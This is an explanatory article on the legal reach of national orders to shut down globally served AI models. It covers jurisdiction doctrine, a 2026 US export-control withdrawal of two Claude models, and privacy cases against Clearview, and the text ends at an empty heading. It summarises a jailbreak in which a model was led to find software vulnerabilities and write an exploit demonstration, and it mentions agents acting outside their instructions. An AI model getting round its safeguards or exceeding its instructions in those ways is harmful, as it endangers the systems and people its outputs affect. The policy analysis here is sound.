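# How far a national order to shut down a globally served AI model reaches

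## What does it take to shut down a model that is served around the world?

An AI model such as Anthropic's Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Most leading developers keep their weights private and sell access, so a company in one country may control a model that runs on computers in several others and has users in nearly every country. A shutdown order is a government command to stop such a model from working for some or all users. The US government issued one in June 2026, which led to the worldwide withdrawal of two Claude models.

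How far a shutdown order reaches depends largely on where the developer, the servers and the users are. The developer's country is where the company that controls the model is incorporated or run, and that country's courts can compel the company directly. A servers' country is any country that houses computers running the model. A users' country is any country where people use the model, even if the developer has no staff, property or machines there. These may all be the same country for somebody using Claude in California, but three different countries for somebody in Nairobi.

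### How a model reaches its users

When a person types a question into a chatbot, the text travels to a data centre. Specialised chips there use a copy of the model's weights to compute an answer (a step known as inference) and send it back. The person's phone holds no part of the model. Businesses use the model through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers.

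A developer can run many identical copies of a model and send each request to whichever has room. Anthropic's *Data residency*, a page of instructions for business customers, describes the options on the company's own API. By default, a request may run in any geography where Anthropic has capacity. A customer can keep the computing in the United States for 1.1 times the usual price. The setting doesn't restrict where the customer is, so a firm in Brazil can choose US-only processing. An order to cut off one country's users depends on where those users are, which is harder to find out than where the computing takes place.

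Cloud companies also resell the models. Customers can get Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the developer has less control over those copies. According to the AWS help page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon keeps each developer's models in dedicated accounts inside its own network, which the developer cannot access. Amazon presents this as a privacy protection, but it presumably also means that Amazon would have to act to shut down its working copy of the weights.

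Google Cloud lets customers send Claude requests to one fixed location, to a group of locations within the US or the EU, or to anywhere in the world with spare capacity. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists much the same options for Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Customers whose data must stay in a particular region buy one of the first two options, so the cloud company has to keep copies of the model ready in several places.

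Some developers go further and publish their weights for anyone to download. Anyone who has the file can then run the model on their own or rented machines without sending requests to the developer. For these open-weight models, the developer's own service, if there is one, is only one of many sources.

### What "shut down" can mean

The narrowest kind of shutdown blocks users in one country and leaves service unchanged for everyone else. The developer refuses requests that appear to come from that country (geoblocking), and each cloud reseller has to do the same for its own customers.

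Ending service everywhere takes the same people. The developer switches off its app and API for all users, and the resellers take down the copies they run. The weights stay in storage, so service can resume whenever someone decides to restart it.

To delete the weights, the developer and every cloud company that hosts the model must erase all their copies, including the developer's backups. If the developer has published the weights, everyone who downloaded them must do the same. Any remaining copy works as well as the original, so the deletion fails if even one is missed.

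American lawmakers have started to draw distinctions of this sort. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from the Democratic representative Ted Lieu, would make large AI companies maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the model down.

The bill also mentions milder measures, such as slowing the service, disabling one capability, or moving operations that depend on the model to an earlier version. A company under an order would have to preserve the weights and the operating records, so the bill does not seem to call for deletion, despite its name. The listed measures do not include cutting off service to a single country.

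The bill, H.R. 9917, was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It was still not law in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress began.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that stopping an AI system is an institutional practice, which the image of a switch misrepresents. It requires someone with the authority to act and evidence that others accept. Control over an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) is divided among developers, cloud companies, businesses and users, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another. This description applies nearly as well to an ordinary chatbot hosted on three clouds.

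### Why take the decision away from the developer?

If no one intervenes, the developer decides whether to shut the model down. But it loses revenue for every hour the model is off. It also holds most of the evidence needed to judge the danger, including test results, usage logs and incident reports. The developer may well decide honestly, but outsiders have little means of checking.

Some evidence suggests that missing authority is a problem in practice. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after sorting, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible and the harm was informational or economic, as with deepfakes and fraud, the gap was mostly legal, in that some means of intervening existed but no one had clear authority to use it. For physical harms and for agents,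 the technical means were mostly missing. The percentages are rough because the classification depends on a language model's judgement of what could have happened.

The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a shutdown after a "covered incident". This includes interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a loss of control over the model, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and appeal to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey the order while the Secretary reconsidered. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Much of the evidence would first come from the company, which would have 15 days to report an incident, but the Secretary could issue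 subpoenas and would have to verify afterwards that the company had complied. Calls for such powers grew louder in the autumn of 2026. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) links these calls to worries about agents that act outside their instructions.

Governments can also make the wrong decision, and the people harmed may live in other countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, points out that an administrative order can at any moment remove a model that customers reach through a commercial interface, without notice and usually without any remedy under the contract. A hospital abroad that relied on the model would have had no say in choosing the government that removed it.

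Giving the decision to a government also limits how far it reaches, because a developer can stop its own service in every country at once, while a government's power is tied to its territory. The Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing. Its definition does not mention where the company is based, so a Chinese or French developer could qualify on paper. Under international law, it is a separate question whether an American official could make that developer comply.

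### Making a rule and making someone obey it

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people and events. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out the standard American definitions of three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law to someone, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience. For example, a parliament prescribes when it forbids AI models that help people make nerve agents, a tribunal adjudicates when it finds that a particular model does so, and the police enforce when they arrive at the data centre.

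The classic case on the limits of these powers began just before midnight on 2 August 1926, when the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean and cut it in two. Eight Turkish nationals died. The *Lotus* sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law permitted it, while Turkey argued that it could do so unless a rule prohibited it. The two governments took the dispute to The Hague.

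In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, found for Turkey. It held that a state has wide freedom to apply its own law, in its own courts, to things that happened abroad, but may not use its power in any form inside another state's borders unless a rule permits it. Turkish law could therefore apply to an error made on a French ship, but Turkish police could arrest Demons only because he had come to Constantinople. If the *Lotus* had turned back to Marseille, Turkey could still have charged him but would not have had him in custody to put on trial.

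The generous half has weakened. A state that wants to regulate conduct abroad must now show a link between itself and that conduct, according to *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (2024) by van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, a joint Chinese and European group of lawyers. The strict half still holds. A state may not send its agents to seize a person or property, or perform any governmental act, on another state's soil without that state's consent (Oxman, *Jurisdiction of States*, 2007).

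For an AI service, the links that matter most are these:

- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens within its borders, including an act that begins there and finishes elsewhere, or the reverse. Online, van Benthem and colleagues see a growing emphasis on the place where an act finishes, partly because cloud computing makes it so hard to say where processing happened. That favours the country where a model's answer arrives.
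- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own nationals anywhere. For companies this usually means the place of incorporation or the head office, and it is why the developer's country can tell the developer what to do in the rest of the world.
- **Effects.** A state may regulate conduct that takes place wholly abroad if it has a "substantial effect" at home, in the American wording that H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces.

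Effects within a country are the most contested of these grounds. This ground took hold in competition law, where a foreign cartel can raise domestic prices, but online activity can have effects almost anywhere. Some courts and legislatures therefore also require that the company deliberately aimed its service at the country. A developer that sells subscriptions in the local currency would have trouble denying that it did.

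Several states can have good grounds for jurisdiction over the same service at once, and Oxman considers the case where one forbids what another requires. Courts sometimes hold back out of respect for the other state's interests, a practice known as comity. Ryngaert finds too little consistent practice among states to call such balancing of states' interests a binding rule of customary law.

Views also differ on when enforcement abroad begins. Suppose a regulator emails a binding order to a company overseas. One view is that enforcement abroad doesn't begin until somebody tries to collect the fine. Shurson (2025), in *Investigative Jurisdiction*, takes the more common view that an order backed by a penalty is already an exercise of compulsory power. States send such orders anyway. Belgian courts, for instance, have required a US-based provider to hand over data or pay a penalty. Shurson would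 allow the practice within limits, but only for collecting digital evidence in criminal cases. That argument doesn't cover ordering a foreign company to switch off its product, which interferes with far more than one suspect's emails.

### One model, four countries

Suppose a developer in country A runs a model on servers in A and B, and people in A, B, C and D use it. The developer keeps the model's weights private and has no office, staff, bank account or machine in D. No cloud company runs the model there either. D's government decides the model is dangerous and orders it shut down.

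D has the right to make the rule, at least for its own users, since the answers arrive on its territory. Its regulator can hold a hearing and announce a decision even if the developer does not take part. But D's police cannot enter the data centre in B. Although D can fine the developer, the developer has no assets there to seize, and A's courts are unlikely to collect the money because, as Oxman notes, courts rarely apply another state's administrative or criminal law.

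D's government can then act only on the people and equipment inside D. It can forbid residents to use the model, tell local firms to stop building on it, and order network operators to block the connection. These measures can make the model hard to reach from D, but D cannot by itself end the service in C or make anyone delete the weights.

C is in the same position as D. B can do more because it can seize the machines on its soil, though the developer may reroute the traffic to A. Only A can give the developer an order in person and back it with force.

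Small changes in the facts could change all of this. The developer might obey D just to stay on good terms with a country whose market it hopes to enter. If it opens a sales office in D, with a manager and a bank account, D can summon the manager and seize the account, just as Turkey had people and property within reach once the *Lotus* had docked.

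## What happened when the developer's own government gave the order?

In June 2026, the United States used its powers as the developer's home country against Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco. The Commerce Department sent the company one letter on a Friday afternoon, and by the end of the night two of Anthropic's models had stopped working for every customer in the world.

### Three days on the market

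Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems, through its Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests resembling hacking and redirect them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

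At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg later obtained a copy, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date and did not say what the danger was.

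The order took effect at once. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm whose client sued over the order, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. That night the company switched both models off for all users and left its other models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow flaw.

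### What the government was afraid of

Commerce has not published its evidence, so the government's side comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters and from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. They described a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model does something its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable 5.

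On the day of the order, an administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had sent the letter after being alarmed by another company's claim to have jailbroken the model and failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. Sacks gave a similar account, reported in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak was serious enough to make the model work as a cyber weapon. The official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. That reason would hold even if the jailbreak were trivial, which suggests that the model's capabilities worried officials at least as much as the jailbreak did.

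Anthropic replied that the trick was trivial. On 12 June it said it had received only verbal evidence of the technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. By the end of the month, after studying the report with Amazon and the government, it said Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

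Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but anyone who has the Amazon report can repeat them, and the government has not published a different result. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported that more than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter dated 14 June asking for the controls to be lifted. *The Anthropic episode*, by the legal scholar Théodore Christakis, cites press reports that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

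Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, handles such assessments. Anthropic says that researchers from the center tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards whose supposed weakness led to the order.

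### How a letter became a rule for one company

Lutnick relied on export control law, which lets the US government stop sensitive goods and know-how from leaving the country. The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies through the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover physical goods, software and technical information that are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

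BIS can publish a new control for the whole industry, which usually takes time and may involve public comment. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Kessler told the committee that these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

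A licence requirement applies only if there is an export. Besides sending an item abroad, this includes a "deemed export", which occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The release counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. A foreign person, for this purpose, is an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an organisation incorporated outside the United States. Showing controlled blueprints to a Canadian engineer in Seattle, for example, counts as an export to Canada. This rule is why the letter covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

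Lutnick cited two legal grounds for the licence requirement, and neither fits it well. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied equally to Canada and Japan. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the law firm found no precedent for applying this ground to every foreign person regardless of country.

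The other ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask, among other things, whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the same section. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) also asked whether other models had the same capability and who would decide when access could return. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

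### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

When someone in Lyon asks Claude a question, only text travels, and the model's weights stay in the data centre. Whether anything has been exported depends on what the controlled item is, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

The weights are the easiest case because they are technology in file form. But a control on the weights alone would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Rozenshtein points out that these employees include some of the people Anthropic might need to repair the flaw.

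The government could make a stronger case based on the model's answers. Under the regulations, "technology" includes information necessary for the development or use of a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might count. But almost no answers give that kind of help. To forbid all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to catch the dangerous ones, which the two sides disagreed about. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick named the models as the controlled items and did not mention individual outputs.

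That leaves access to the running model, which the letter seemed to cover but which BIS had for years not treated as an export. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet falls outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. The one exception is that a provider needs a licence if it knows its service will directly help with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

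A 2011 opinion dealt with deemed exports and a cloud provider's foreign staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considered customers who use a program on a distant server without downloading it, which is close to how people use Claude. The bureau found no export of software but said there might be an export of technology, and a lawyer for the Commerce Department would presumably start from that possibility. Mayer Brown reports that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026, and that companies across the industry had relied on them.

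Congress had also been acting as though BIS lacked the power to regulate remote access to controlled items. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power, by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) explained that the bill was needed because BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. The Senate had not passed the bill when Lutnick acted on 12 June as though this loophole were already closed. It still had not done so by 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to close it.

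Commerce does have an argument that giving access to a model may amount to releasing its technology. A company that puts enough questions to a model can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds the argument a considerable stretch and compares the case to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the version of a program that people can read, but exempts object code, the version that machines run, even though a skilled engineer can, with effort, work back from object code to source code. BIS also does not count merely potential access to technology as a release.

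Rozenshtein was less skeptical and called the legal authority plausible, though he did so on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Both views can be right about different parts of the order. Commerce probably could have stopped Anthropic from sending the weights abroad, but its power to stop someone in France from using Fable 5 is much less clear.

### Why Americans lost access too

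Read literally, the letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving US citizens and permanent residents inside the United States. Anthropic could roughly estimate a user's location from the internet connection, but location wasn't enough, because the letter barred it from serving a French student in Boston but not an American in the next room. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it blocked all users.

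Business customers made it even harder to sort users by nationality. A hospital or law firm that builds the model into its own software sends requests through the API under its own account, and Anthropic doesn't normally know which employee typed the question, let alone that employee's nationality. The industry had little reason to build such checks, because BIS had told cloud providers in 2009 that they didn't have to ask about users' nationality.

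Ninety minutes was plainly too short to start readmitting American companies that could vouch for their staff. The controls eventually lasted eighteen days, which might have been enough to readmit some of them, though a mistake could have brought criminal penalties. Anthropic chose to negotiate for everyone's access at once. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It gave American customers as much reason to complain as foreign ones.

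The cloud companies' copies also went offline. Lutnick had addressed the letter to Anthropic, but when the controls ended, Anthropic said it would restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services as quickly as possible, after its own apps and API. It is not public who took those copies down. "Is informed" letters are private, so Commerce may have written to the cloud companies too, or they may have followed Anthropic's lead.

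### A switch aimed at Europe?

European politicians read the shutdown as proof that Washington could and would cut Europe off. Christakis, who teaches law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks they misread it. In his view, the administration wanted the models shut down for everyone, including Americans, but had no law that let it order this directly. Export control was the strongest tool it could use that afternoon, and export control works by treating foreigners differently from Americans. In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted the export of strong encryption while Americans remained free to use it at home.

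Much depends on whether other powers were really missing, and Christakis goes through the candidates:

- **Emergency economic powers.** The president can restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency, but the threat must come at least substantially from abroad. The statute also exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers.
- **The Defense Production Act.** This lets the government make companies accept and prioritise defence orders. It is a poor fit for making a company withdraw something.
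- **Product recall.** The United States has no equivalent for AI software of the Food and Drug Administration's powers over medicines.

Christakis says American lawyers might find other legal theories, but doubts that any would have worked as quickly. The *Harvard Law Review* essay describes emergency powers as an even weaker legal basis than export control. Rozenshtein says Congress would need to create a proper framework if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off. The later Kill Switch Act is one attempt to create such a framework.

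The argument about the law is persuasive. The argument about motive rests on press reports of what officials asked for first, as Christakis acknowledges. A wish to punish Anthropic can't be ruled out, though that would not amount to a plan against Europe. The company was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order.

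Christakis also stresses that Americans and Europeans both lost the models, which was true at first. When access began to return, American organisations regained it first, and the order had also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models at the time, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the same letter would have left Fable 5 running only for Americans. Whatever Washington intended in June, a developer that verifies its users' identities could receive the same order and carry it out exactly as written.

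### How the controls came off

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, and its co-founder Tom Brown led talks with Lutnick and others. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, kept a low profile. People familiar with the talks said this had reduced the friction, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

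Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes from a second letter, in which he lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, who had been barred from the model for two weeks. Because the letter approved whole organisations, nobody had to check individual users' nationalities. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

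Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned from 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also made promises to the government. Spencer Fane lists the three in Lutnick's letter: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised early access for government testers and computing power for joint research.

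Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, the exact terms of which are not public. Commerce therefore gave up the order but kept much of the influence it had gained through it, without having to defend its reading of export law to anyone.

### The lawsuit that ended too early

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that builds drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its software ran on Anthropic's models and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, so this American business would have lost out even under the narrowest reading of the letter.

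Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a temporary block in the meantime. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and that Fable 5 and its answers were the kind of informational materials that sanctions law protects. Anthropic did not join the case. When asked about it, the company said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly.

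The controls ended a week later, before any ruling. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Restoring access had left little for a judge to order. No court has decided whether remote use of a model is an export, and a government that lifts its orders within a few weeks could keep avoiding that decision.

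Anthropic is willing to fight its own government when it sees the need. It sued over the Pentagon's measures, and Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that it won in August, with a narrower case still before an appeals court. But that litigation took months, and this time each week of delay would have kept its two best models off the market. The company was also preparing to go public. For both reasons, at least in June, it had more to gain from settling than from setting a legal precedent.

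### OpenAI and the power of a request

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6, would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Wingrove and Metz report that the government had approved the partners, and that OpenAI limited the release at the administration's request. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and expected to offer the model more widely within weeks.

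This differed little from an order. On 2 June the president had signed an executive order that invites developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary such a review can be now that Anthropic has been through export controls. Kessler came close to answering that in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory cooperate. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

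A request like this affects people outside the United States as much as a letter does. If OpenAI holds back a model in San Francisco, people in Nairobi can't use it either. But a request is harder to challenge because there is no order for anyone to take to court.

### What held the order together

In June the developer's own government had Fable 5 withdrawn worldwide in a few hours, and no foreign government or court had to agree. The government's legal theory was doubtful, but the order worked because Anthropic obeyed first and argued afterwards. If Anthropic had kept the model running, the Commerce Department would have had to seek penalties, and a judge might well have asked what exactly had been exported.

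The circumstances were also unusually favourable to Washington. Anthropic's headquarters and senior managers were within reach of American courts. The cloud companies that resold its models were American too, so even copies running in European data centres would have been under the control of firms that Commerce could write to directly. Neither model had published weights, so there were no publicly released copies to track down. And the order lasted less than three weeks, which gave customers little time to change suppliers and foreign governments little time to do more than protest. A year-long order would give both time to act.

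## What have data-protection orders against foreign AI companies achieved?

The United States could stop Fable 5 in an evening because Anthropic was within its reach. Most governments would be in the position of country D, where people use the model but the developer has no office, staff or money. Data-protection authorities, which enforce privacy law, have often given orders from that position. In the past five years they have ordered American and Chinese AI companies to stop serving people, delete files and pay fines, and the companies have responded in very different ways.

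A data-protection order can come close to shutting down an AI model within one country, although privacy law wasn't written to deal with dangerous models. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user typed, which often includes personal data, and the company usually holds the user's email address too. If an authority forbids a company to process the personal data of people in Italy, the company can't lawfully run its chatbot there.

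### How European privacy law reaches a company abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Each member state has its own enforcement authority, which can order a company to stop processing data and fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Under Article 3 of the GDPR, a company with an office or subsidiary in the EU must comply for the data it handles in connection with that office or subsidiary. A company with no presence there must comply if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, even for free, or if it monitors their behavior there. The first condition covers a chatbot with European users, but a website being accessible in Europe is not enough. Authorities look for signs that the company meant to serve Europeans, such as a local language or currency. The second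 condition covers companies that gather information about people who may never have been their customers.

In international law terms, Article 3 of the GDPR is a claim of jurisdiction to prescribe. Article 27 helps a little with enforcement by requiring most companies outside the EU that are subject to the GDPR to appoint a representative in the EU, to whom authorities and members of the public can write. The representative can be a firm that does this for many clients, and appointing one does not place any of the company's managers, servers or bank accounts in Europe.

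The UK kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU, and Canadian courts have interpreted provincial privacy laws to reach about as far.

### Clearview AI in the British and Canadian courts

Clearview AI is an American company that sells a face search service. Its software collects photographs of faces from public websites such as Facebook and YouTube and converts each face into a set of measurements. A client, usually a police force or another government agency, uploads a picture of someone and gets back matching photographs with links to their sources. Clearview held about 30 billion images in 2023 and now claims more than 60 billion, according to the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb. It did not ask the people in the images for consent.

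The UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, but in October 2023 a tribunal ruled on appeal that the Commissioner had no power over the company. According to *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, a note from the London barristers' chambers 11KBW, the tribunal accepted that the GDPR reached far enough geographically but thought that Clearview's work fell outside its subject matter. Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies, and the GDPR excludes some state activities.

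The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). Clearview had argued that regulating a supplier to foreign police would offend comity. The judges answered that the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control, and that a private company does not fall under it just because its work overlaps with its clients' police work.

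The tribunal also read "monitoring" broadly. It held that a company can monitor people without anyone watching them, if its machines collect, sort and store data that someone may later use to profile them. The GDPR also applies to processing "related to" monitoring, which the tribunal held includes supplying data for somebody else's monitoring. An AI developer whose customers use its model to profile people in Britain might come under the same rule, depending on what data it handles for those customers.

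The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. But in December 2025, three and a half years after the fine, Clearview received permission to take the question of whether the Commissioner had jurisdiction to impose it to the Court of Appeal, according to an updated statement from the Commissioner's office, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

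In Canada, Clearview stopped selling to clients in July 2020, while four privacy commissioners were investigating it, but it kept collecting images of Canadians' faces. In December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner ordered it to stay out of the province's market and to make "best efforts" to stop collecting images of people there without their consent and to delete those it already had.

Clearview argued that provincial law couldn't apply because it had no customers left in British Columbia, nobody had shown that any of the servers were there, and its software collected faces regardless of where they came from, so any contact with the province was incidental. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), the Court of Appeal for British Columbia treated this last point as a reason to apply the law. Clearview's product depends on collecting faces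 from everywhere, and the company said it could not exclude British Columbia. Access to the province was therefore essential to the business, which established the "real and substantial connection" that Canadian law requires.

The judges thought that the location of servers and users mattered much less than it had twenty years earlier. They reasoned that if Clearview were right, any company that gathered personal information through a worldwide search would be immune from local privacy law. Clearview warned that, if it lost, one photograph of one British Columbian would be enough to bring a company under the province's law. The court replied that this case concerned the systematic collection of billions of images, and that several regulators can properly have jurisdiction over the same conduct. In *BC Court of Appeal affirms extraterritorial reach of BC privacy law* (2026), Kirsten Thompson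 and Rachel Macklin, lawyers at Dentons, advise companies that scrape websites or hold AI training data to check whether they are exposed.

### "Impossible to comply"

Clearview also told the commissioners that it could not comply with their recommendations, because it could not identify and delete images of Canadians from photographs alone. This is at least partly true, since a photograph of a face doesn't show where the person lives. Clearview kept collecting images of people everywhere, whereas Anthropic cut off all its users when it could not tell foreign ones from American ones.

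Clearview's defence was weakened by an agreement it had made in litigation in Illinois, to take steps to stop acquiring the facial data of Illinois residents and to block its clients from searching the data it already had. When British Columbia's commissioner asked for something similar, Clearview said it couldn't do it and did not explain why. The court considered this a good reason for an order to make best efforts. Such an order obliges the company to meet with the regulator and show what it can do, but doesn't require it to do the impossible.

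This seems a sensible way to deal with a company that knows far more about its own system than any regulator does. An order to withdraw an AI model from one country could take the same form, because the developer will never be able to locate every user perfectly. The approach assumes, however, that the company will take part in the proceedings. The court held that the order was enforceable in the sense that its wording was precise enough. It did not have to consider how a commissioner in Victoria would make a company in the United States obey. Illinois got its concessions through a lawsuit in the United States, where Clearview is based.

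Clearview is still litigating in Canada. It applied to the Supreme Court of Canada in April for permission to appeal, and the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision by early June. An Alberta court also held in May 2025 that the province's law applied to Clearview. The Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* found only a confidentiality ruling in Quebec.

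### A hundred million euros in fines

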